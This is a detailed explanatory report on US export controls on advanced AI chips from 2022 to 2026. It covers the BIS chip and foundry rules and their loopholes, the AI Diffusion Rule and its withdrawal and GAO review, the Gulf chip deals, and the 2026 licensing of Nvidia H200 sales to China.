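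In February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief said that the company had started shipping alternative products to China that needed no licence, Fortune (2024) reported. The government had not granted Nvidia a single licence to ship the restricted ones. China had once provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and its share had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage. (BIS left the H20 free of licensing until April 2025.)

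### Chinese companies outside China

Under the 2022 rule, the licence requirement for a chip depended mainly on where it was going. A Shanghai cloud company that could not import H100s could set up a subsidiary in, say, Germany and buy them there, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or some other control applied. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

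BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply the chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applied even in the countries of America's closest allies. BIS said it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in third countries to keep training AI models.

BIS also reviewed applications differently depending on where the buyer's parent company was based. A Vietnamese company ordering H100s could expect approval, while a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover shipments to such subsidiaries, because a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to a Chinese company's German subsidiary might otherwise not have been subject to the EAR.

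The requirement depended on what the seller knew about the buyer's ownership. BIS recognised that ownership could be hard to determine, and asked the public how to define a company's headquarters and whether sellers could get the information they needed.

The first rules also applied only to companies that acquired chips. If a Chinese developer rented time in a data centre owned by an American or Malaysian firm, nobody had supplied a chip to a Chinese company, so the rules did not apply. BIS knew about this gap too and asked cloud providers how they might identify customers training powerful models.

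BIS also asked whether it could exempt chips based on link speed, which it had just dropped as a test for control. The exempt chips would work at full speed in a group of, for example, up to 256, but could exchange no more than one gigabyte a second with anything outside the group. Such a group could train small or medium models but not the largest.

### April 2024: repairing the repair

On 4 April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) corrected several mistakes in the 2023 rule. Most were small. Eleven entries in the control list referred to a "Note 4" that BIS had deleted before publication, and an editing error had removed a sentence from the encryption rules.

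A more important mistake involved certain high-performance computers, which had needed a licence for every country except Canada. When BIS created a new category in 2023 for those containing a 3A090 chip, it accidentally left out the worldwide requirement. As a result, for four and a half months, putting a more powerful AI chip into such a computer reduced the number of countries for which it needed a licence. BIS acknowledged that it had "in essence" decontrolled these computers for many destinations, including close allies.

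In its controls on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, BIS had also unintentionally left out masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the stencils factories use to print the most advanced chips.

The corrections included some policy changes. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for less powerful chips and gaming hardware in some end-use controls. It also clarified that the notice procedure applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and required sellers to state the chip's TPP and performance density in the notice.

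### December 2024: memory

BIS next addressed high-bandwidth memory, which its performance measures did not cover. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside a processor, which can then fetch data much faster. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chips needs this memory as much as Nvidia does.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore required licences for the memory itself. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* places this control in a new paragraph, 3A090.c. It covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS also added two foreign direct product rules and controls on chipmaking equipment to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips at home.

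The memory control did not stop sales of the H20 to China because paragraph 3A090.c excludes memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could not freely buy memory stacks for its own chips, but it could still buy Nvidia's H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

BIS released the rule on 2 December, and it took effect the same day, with some compliance dates at the end of the month. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, and by restricting graphite exports, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

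### January 2025: presume the chip is restricted

The last of these rules was about foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry such as TSMC may not know how powerful a customer's finished chip will be. If a Chinese designer says its chip is below the 3A090 thresholds, the foundry has to decide whether to believe the claim.

In 2023 BIS had given foundries a warning sign to look for, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. (The A100 has about 54 billion.) A foundry that saw this sign had to investigate before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later found several ways round it:

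- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the 3A090 thresholds.
- A customer could order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product.
- Contracts could forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and the file might not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

BIS called the risk of false declarations "not hypothetical" but named no case in its reasons. The obvious one became public in October 2024, when news organisations reported that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had been on the Entity List since 2019. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, a companion rule added Sophgo and 15 other organisations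 to the Entity List, 14 of the 16 under China and two under Singapore.

The foundry rule reversed the starting assumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a "16/14 nanometre" process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and needs a licence. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is one that BIS has approved or that counts as "authorised". To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partner countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS.
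2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

Suppose a little-known designer in Singapore orders a 7-nanometre chip and says it is for video processing. Under the 2023 guidance, the foundry could have accepted that statement if it saw no warning signs. Under the 2025 rule, it must treat the chip as restricted until it can use one of the rule's exceptions, and Singapore is in neither partner group. BIS chose the manufacturing process and transistor count as criteria because the foundry and the packaging company can check them without relying on the customer.

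The presumption could cover many harmless products, since phones and laptops also use chips made on these processes. BIS limited this effect by at first treating every eligible designer as authorised. Under the rule as issued, from 13 April 2026 a designer also had to have applied for approval, and its authorised status would lapse 180 days after it applied.

### A responsive lever or a badly drawn one?

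BIS never finished taking comments on a measure before the measure took effect.

| Measure | When it took effect | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, August 2022 | On receipt | None requested |
| Chip rule, October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for chips | 31 January 2023, after an extension |
| Revision, October 2023 | 17 November 2023; 23 October for some Nvidia chips | 18 December 2023, as first published |
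| Corrections, April 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 29 April 2024 |
| Memory rule, December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with some later compliance dates | 14 March 2025, after an extension |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | 16 January 2025, with compliance from 31 January | 14 March 2025 |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade body, commented on all four of the later rules. Its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) lists the earlier comments, each on a rule that was already in force.

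Defenders of this approach can point out that BIS fixed a lot quickly. A year after the first rule, it had cut the TPP of the best Nvidia data-centre chip that China could buy without a licence by 85 per cent, from about 15,800 to under 2,400. It had also changed the rule in response to many of the 43 sets of comments it received. For example, it defined the performance formula and removed a worldwide control on some computer technology that it had imposed unintentionally.

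Any numerical threshold also gives companies a reason to design products just below it. A vaguer standard, such as "chips useful for training advanced AI", would be harder to design around, but sellers could not tell what was legal. If BIS had published a proposal first, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled chips during the comment period. On this view, it makes sense to impose a rough control immediately and improve it once companies show where it fails.

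In the 2025 foundry rule, BIS attributed the 2023 revision to "advances in technology". The case against that explanation starts with the A800, which was an A100 with slower links. The loophole existed because the original rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing whichever test was easier to fail. Nvidia had known both measures since the August letter. An outside engineer reading a draft might well have spotted the problem.

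Urgency is also a weaker excuse for the later mistakes. BIS had a year and many comments to draw on before it issued the 2023 revision, but it still accidentally lifted controls on some of the computers it meant to restrict. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. Another said that BIS did not seem ready to advise the public on it. BIS rejected the first complaint, though it simplified parts of the text. It responded to the second by saying that it had trained its staff and published answers to common questions.

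Other commenters objected to the controls themselves, warning that foreign companies would "design out" American components to avoid the EAR, which would weaken American suppliers and make the controls less effective. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its companion rule on chipmaking equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that it had taken a "scalpel approach" and was adjusting the controls to reduce this incentive. The drawback of a narrow control is that it leaves more products just outside it.

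The foundry rule is the best evidence for the defenders. BIS could hardly have known in 2022 how customers would disguise their orders, and the rule replaced a test that relied on their honesty with one based on facts a factory can check. The link test looks more like a drafting error, and the H20 falls between the two. BIS set the 2,400 line itself, so it may have accepted that China would get chips of that strength, but its calculation left out memory, which largely determines how well a chip runs finished models.

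Rewriting a rule also doesn't affect chips already sold. The 2023 revision required a licence for new sales of the A800 and H800, but Chinese companies could keep training models on the ones they had bought.

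## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and how was it undone?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its most ambitious chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country and put AI models under export control for the first time. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

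BIS based its earlier rules on the judgment that even a small number of advanced chips could benefit China's military. The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips in the rest of the world. BIS reasoned that it could slow the spread of leading models by controlling where companies built the large clusters that train them and where they stored the resulting weights.

BIS wanted to slow the spread of advanced AI for several reasons. US intelligence and homeland security officials had warned that advanced models could help people with little expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS again cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the best model weights and the largest computing clusters spread abroad. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age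 of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet that accompanied the rule, added the commercial aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails", with "frontier training at home".

BIS required a licence for everything, then wrote exceptions for the sales it considered safe. It wanted some trade to continue because it accepted that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need data centres abroad to serve their customers.

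### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement covered the chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and the servers that contain them. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, so that it could also control, for example, a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Poland. The seller's obligations depended on where the buyer was located and where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

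| Where the buyer and its parent are based | Treatment of the most powerful chips |
|---|---|
| Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence if the buyer signs a certificate |
| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | No change: a presumption of denial |
| Everywhere else | No licence for small orders; a cap on each country for larger ones; more for data-centre companies that BIS approves |

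BIS said it picked the 18 partners because their governments took steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members qualified. Fortune (2025) reported that the restrictions covered close American trading partners and allies such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

Sales to the 18 partners carried a few conditions, although the White House said that "no restrictions" applied. A buyer there had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies based elsewhere, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on weights. If the buyer was receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s or more, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

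### How many chips could a country buy?

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so a country that bought more powerful chips could buy fewer of them. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a limit by that number gives the approximate number of H100s it would allow.

A buyer outside China and the other D:5 countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. These small orders did not count towards any national cap, and the White House expected them to make up the "overwhelming majority" of orders. But 30 buyers in one country could together import more in a year than the cap allowed that country over three years. BIS tried to limit this by excluding sales through distributors and making each buyer certify its total.

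Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. A government could double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. The rule was unclear about how to count chips toward the cap. It described the cap as a limit on all chips installed by the end of 2027, but also said BIS would add up the licences granted "in a given calendar year".

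Fifty thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for a controlled model, in about two months. (A cluster of 1,700 would need nearly five years.) The cap would therefore have kept a country behind the leading developers only if those developers moved to much larger clusters, which BIS expected them to do.

### Approved companies

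The rule allowed companies to obtain far more chips if they accepted strict security conditions. BIS already had a scheme for approving foreign data centres, called "validated end users", which it now split in two.

Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could apply to become universal validated end users. One approval would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, within three limits:

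- no more than 25 per cent of the company's AI computing power could be outside the United States and the partner countries;
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group;
- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in, for example, the United Arab Emirates. Because the limits were percentages, the company could exceed 70,000 there only by expanding elsewhere too.

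Companies based in other countries, except China and the rest of D:5, could apply to become national validated end users. Approved companies received a separate allowance for each country where they operated, and these allowances rose over time.

| Date | Allowance per company in each country (TPP) | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
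| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require and set the allowance about 12 months behind that estimate. Chips sold to approved companies of either kind did not count towards the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country could therefore end up with many times 50,000 H100s, but mostly in data centres whose owners reported to the US government. National approval also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, so BIS was using access to chips to negotiate with governments as well as companies.

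An approved company had to meet the standard that American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data and have an outside audit every year. The server room could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military. Twice a year, it had to tell BIS how many chips it had and where they were.

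Other rules were meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights over a network. The company had to set a maximum output rate for every connection that could give access to the weights. If a thief could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Copying one terabyte of weights in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

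### An export control on a model

The AI Diffusion Rule created a new classification, 4E091, for model weights, which, unlike chips, are files that anyone can copy in minutes. The classification covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning.

BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability because researchers had found that more computation generally produces better models. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS admitted that better measures might be developed. It also noted that developers of closed models had learned to get more capability from the same computation, which suggests that a fixed threshold would have missed some increasingly capable models.

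The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS judged that, for now, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. Anyone could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control.

The rule also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when one at least as good was freely available. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen above 10²⁶, so the strictness of the US control would have depended partly on which models developers elsewhere, including in China, chose to publish.

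For models that remained under control, the destination and the owner both mattered:

- Developers could send the weights to companies based in the 18 partner countries without a licence.
- Companies based in the United States or a partner country could also store them elsewhere, except in D:5 countries and Macau, if they followed the main security conditions.
- BIS would presume denial for everyone else. It argued that one leak would be enough, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently.

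A new foreign direct product rule applied the same requirements to closed models trained abroad on controlled chips. An Emirati company that trained a large model on H100s in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Egypt. BIS did not restrict foreign customers from using models over the internet.

In the rule, BIS also warned American cloud companies that a foreign company could get around the control by having its American subsidiary train a model in an American data centre and then send it the weights. BIS told cloud providers to ask such customers what they planned to do with the weights, and said that a provider might be liable for aiding a violation if the weights left the country without a licence.

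### Who objected, and who didn't

In a company statement, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, "drafted in secret". He said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The last complaint was weak. Powerful gaming cards did fall under the worldwide licence requirement, but BIS extended an existing exception so that sellers could ship them to any country outside the D:5 group and Macau without applying for a licence.

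Before the rule came out, Glueck (2025), executive vice president of the American software and cloud company Oracle, called a draft "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) agreed with the "China hawks" that beating China in AI and chips was the defining economic and security issue of the time, but thought the rule would set the United States back.

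BIS seems to have underestimated the rule's complexity. It predicted that a worldwide licence requirement would lead to only 800 additional submissions.

Microsoft objected mainly to the treatment of the middle group, which it called "Tier Two". In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, the company said that customers in these countries worried about running short of American technology and would turn to China. It said the rule, if left unchanged, would be "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". That argument depended on China having good chips to sell, and in the same months BIS was restricting memory and foundry services to make sure China had few. Still, a government planning data centres for the next decade might well avoid a supplier that could cut it off, even if the alternative was worse for now.

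Governments left out of the partner group were also unhappy (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). The European Commission complained that the rule divided EU members and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, took the other side. The American company, which makes the Claude models, said in a submission that American dominance in AI depended on keeping an advantage in computing power. It thought the framework would help by keeping powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach. Anthropic buys or rents chips rather than sells them, so a rule that limited foreign demand cost it less than it cost Nvidia. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, though it does not make either company wrong.

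*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggested that the rule might be the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history.

### Withdrawn by press release

Unlike the earlier chip rules, the AI Diffusion Rule gave the public 120 days to comment before anyone had to comply. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to understand the new, global requirements, but the delay also gave the next administration time to drop them.

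According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Trump officials had signalled by early May that they would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, but had reportedly not made a final decision. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also promised that BIS would publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

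Commerce published two versions of the announcement. On the web page, it said it had "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated a day earlier it said it had "initiated" one. But Commerce had not changed the text of the regulations, which still required a licence for every country.

After the announcement, BIS went back to enforcing the controls it had before 2025, which affected countries differently. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to Poland and Switzerland, but buyers there needed no licence under the earlier controls. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023 and still did, so the United States could still bargain over those countries' access to chips.

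### Deals with the Gulf

Microsoft had asked the administration in February to ease the limits on countries including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia (Halligan, 2025, *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*). President Trump arrived in Riyadh on 13 May, the day of the announcement. During his visit to the region, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power.

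American companies were to operate data centres on the campus. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with those of the United States, prevent diversion, and finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and most of the rest to American companies. The yearly total would be ten times the number of chips that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed over three years, without adjusting for the newer chips being more powerful.

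BIS still had to approve chip exports under the agreements. In November 2025, Commerce said that it had authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, so each company could receive at least 1.26 billion TPP. This is well over the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million for a whole country, but the rule would also have allowed a validated Gulf company about 1.58 billion by the end of 2025 if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington. The first approvals for these two companies may therefore not have been much more generous than the rule that the administration had scrapped.

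The larger change was from published terms to negotiated ones. The AI Diffusion Rule listed caps, security conditions and the benefits a government could get in return for assurances, and these were the same for every country in the middle group. In the Gulf, the administration negotiated with one government at a time and asked for investment in the United States as well as security. A negotiated deal can fit the country better, and the Gulf states had money to offer, but a government without an agreement cannot look up how many chips it may buy or what it would have to promise.

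Commentary from Fudan University, in Shanghai, described the Biden framework as largely defensive and the controls of Trump's second term as more "aggressive and transactional". It linked the later controls to a separate Commerce Department programme that promotes exports of complete packages of American AI technology.

The promised replacement took much longer. In March 2026, The Daily Perspective reported in *US Forges Stricter AI Export Controls, Rejects Biden's Complex Framework* (2026) that officials were drafting a licensing system even more complicated than the old one. It would have required advance approval for some purchases by allies and required foreign governments to invest in American AI infrastructure to get chips. The Daily Perspective was a small news site that has since closed, so its report is weak evidence. BIS did not adopt such a system in the rule it published that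 November.

### Was the press release a rule?

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to disapprove the rule.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, treated Commerce's press release as two separate actions. Commerce had only promised to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, so there was no rescission to submit yet. But it had already decided not to enforce the rule, and GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule under the Act.

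The Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements or prescribes law or policy. The announcement came from an agency, applied to everyone who exported the chips, and set out how Commerce would act from then on. GAO then considered three exceptions. The exceptions for rules about a particular company and for rules about an agency's personnel and management did not apply. The third, for procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations, was harder to assess.

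Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation. It cited a 2018 D.C. Circuit case, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not what Congress may review. In any case, the order to enforcement staff was not provisional, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described it as a draft.

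Commerce also said that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2018 it decided that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally did not have to go to Congress, and in 2023 it decided the same about ending a programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico to wait for their hearings. GAO said those cases were different because the migrants' legal position came from immigration statutes, which neither policy changed. The duties in the AI Diffusion Rule came from the rule itself, so by refusing to enforce any of it, Commerce had in practice suspended them all.

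This distinction is imperfect, because the AI Diffusion Rule was also still legally binding, so one could say that Commerce had left the underlying obligations alone. GAO's stronger point was that the policy covered every company and every requirement, with no end date. Commerce had also damaged its own case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that it hardly affected anyone outside the agency.

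The decision had little practical force. GAO can't make an agency submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it. If Commerce had submitted the policy and Congress had voted to disapprove it, President Trump could have vetoed the resolution. Even a successful resolution would only have cancelled the non-enforcement policy, without requiring BIS to bring a case against anyone. The main lesson for exporters was that a later administration could in theory have pursued companies for shipping chips without the required licences, although a company that had relied on an official announcement would have had a good defence.

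When GAO discussed the steps that Commerce still had to take, it cited the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure. It missed that ECRA exempts BIS from that procedure, as BIS noted in the AI Diffusion Rule. The long delay looks stranger given that BIS could have deleted the text at any time with a rule that took effect on the day of publication.

### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

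Because the old text remained in place, some companies became unsure after May 2025 whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied.

The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the licensing provisions for the most powerful chips so that they applied to all destinations. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, for example, needed a licence under that worldwide requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce. A seller who read the regulations alongside the press release could reasonably wonder whether the older, narrower requirement still applied.

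BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement and 19 days after GAO's decision. It said in guidance that the requirement had applied all along, as the law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients. BIS presented this as an explanation of existing law, so it gave no grace period for sales already made. A seller that had guessed wrong might have broken the law without knowing it.

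### Formal rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, about 18 months after promising to do so. The bureau stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rule that removed it also restricted remote access to computing power.

The rescission covered the worldwide licence requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that the AI Diffusion Rule had made, including the national caps and the control on model weights. In its summary, BIS did not name any part of the framework it was keeping. The older controls remained in force, including the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents. The separate foundry rule of January 2025 also remained, and BIS now tightened it.

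Some of the framework's ideas came back in a narrower form. The new licence requirement covered five high-risk countries instead of the whole world, and it exempted American companies, much as the AI Diffusion Rule had given trusted companies easier access. The 2025 certificate for buyers in partner countries was also meant to stop them from renting out too much computing power to the wrong customers, and in November 2026 BIS introduced a separate control for that purpose.

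## How were chip sales to China stopped, reopened and charged for?

The AI Diffusion Rule left the treatment of China unchanged, but the Trump administration changed it separately, starting with the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed, or both. BIS's published thresholds in 3A090 did not cover those two features, so the letter closed a gap in 3A090 without amending it. AMD received a similar instruction about its MI308.

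Nvidia had already built H20s and ordered parts for more, but had few customers for them outside China. It warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion and recorded $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended in late April. The 2022 letter about the A100 and H100 had put only about $400 million of sales at risk.

The halt lasted three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS kept the licence requirement but agreed to approve applications, which left it free to halt sales again.

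In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips in return for the export licences. Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive "15% or more" but had published no regulation requiring it. The arrangement probably raised very little money, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October.

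President Trump announced the larger change in December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump did not specify what the 25 per cent would be a share of. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with 2,368 for the H20. Within eight months, the administration had gone from blocking the H20 to allowing a chip with almost seven times its computing power.

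### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS turned the announcement into a final rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule kept the licence requirement but moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

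BIS seems to have set these limits to fit AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within them, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB300, are too powerful to qualify.

A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), reads this as excluding designs made only for export. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip just under the limit, as it did with the A800 and H20.

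The exporter then has to certify that sales to China will not leave American customers short. It must have enough stock to fill existing and new American orders for advanced chips without delay, and foundries must not divert capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The second condition is hard to verify. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so making an extra H200 for China could well displace a Blackwell chip for an American customer. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to keep production forecasts and reports on factory use, because it expects BIS to examine such claims.

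BIS also capped volume. The total computing power of a product that a company ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of the same product to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American users, it could send at most 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

Other conditions concern the Chinese customer:

- No military, intelligence or blacklisted user may receive the chips or use them remotely.
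- The customer must screen its own clients, and the exporter must describe the physical security of the site.
- The exporter must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are.
- If the customer rents out computing power, it may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

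The last condition restored a control on model weights, for these customers only, eight months after Commerce had stopped enforcing the general control. Compliance depends on what happens inside a Chinese data centre, which an American exporter cannot easily observe. Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer's signed promise won't protect a seller who has other evidence that the promise is probably false.

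Finally, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States and confirm in writing, for each shipment, that they perform as the application described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese owners and no financial ties to the exporter or the user. It may test a sample, but it must pick the sample itself.

The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for the same chip if a seller wants to ship it straight from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. Tencent could therefore get a case-by-case review for an H200 shipped from the United States to Shenzhen, but not for one going to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore.

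### How many chips did BIS approve, and how many arrived?

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish the figures for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. He had warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy such chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

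From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If every approved chip were an H200, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the basic three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Poland.

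The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, but they can still qualify for licences because its list is not part of the EAR. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that the four accounted for over 30 per cent of the chips and doubted that Commerce had reviewed the licences seriously. Commerce replied that its rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

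The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres than BIS approved:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked BIS for permission to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
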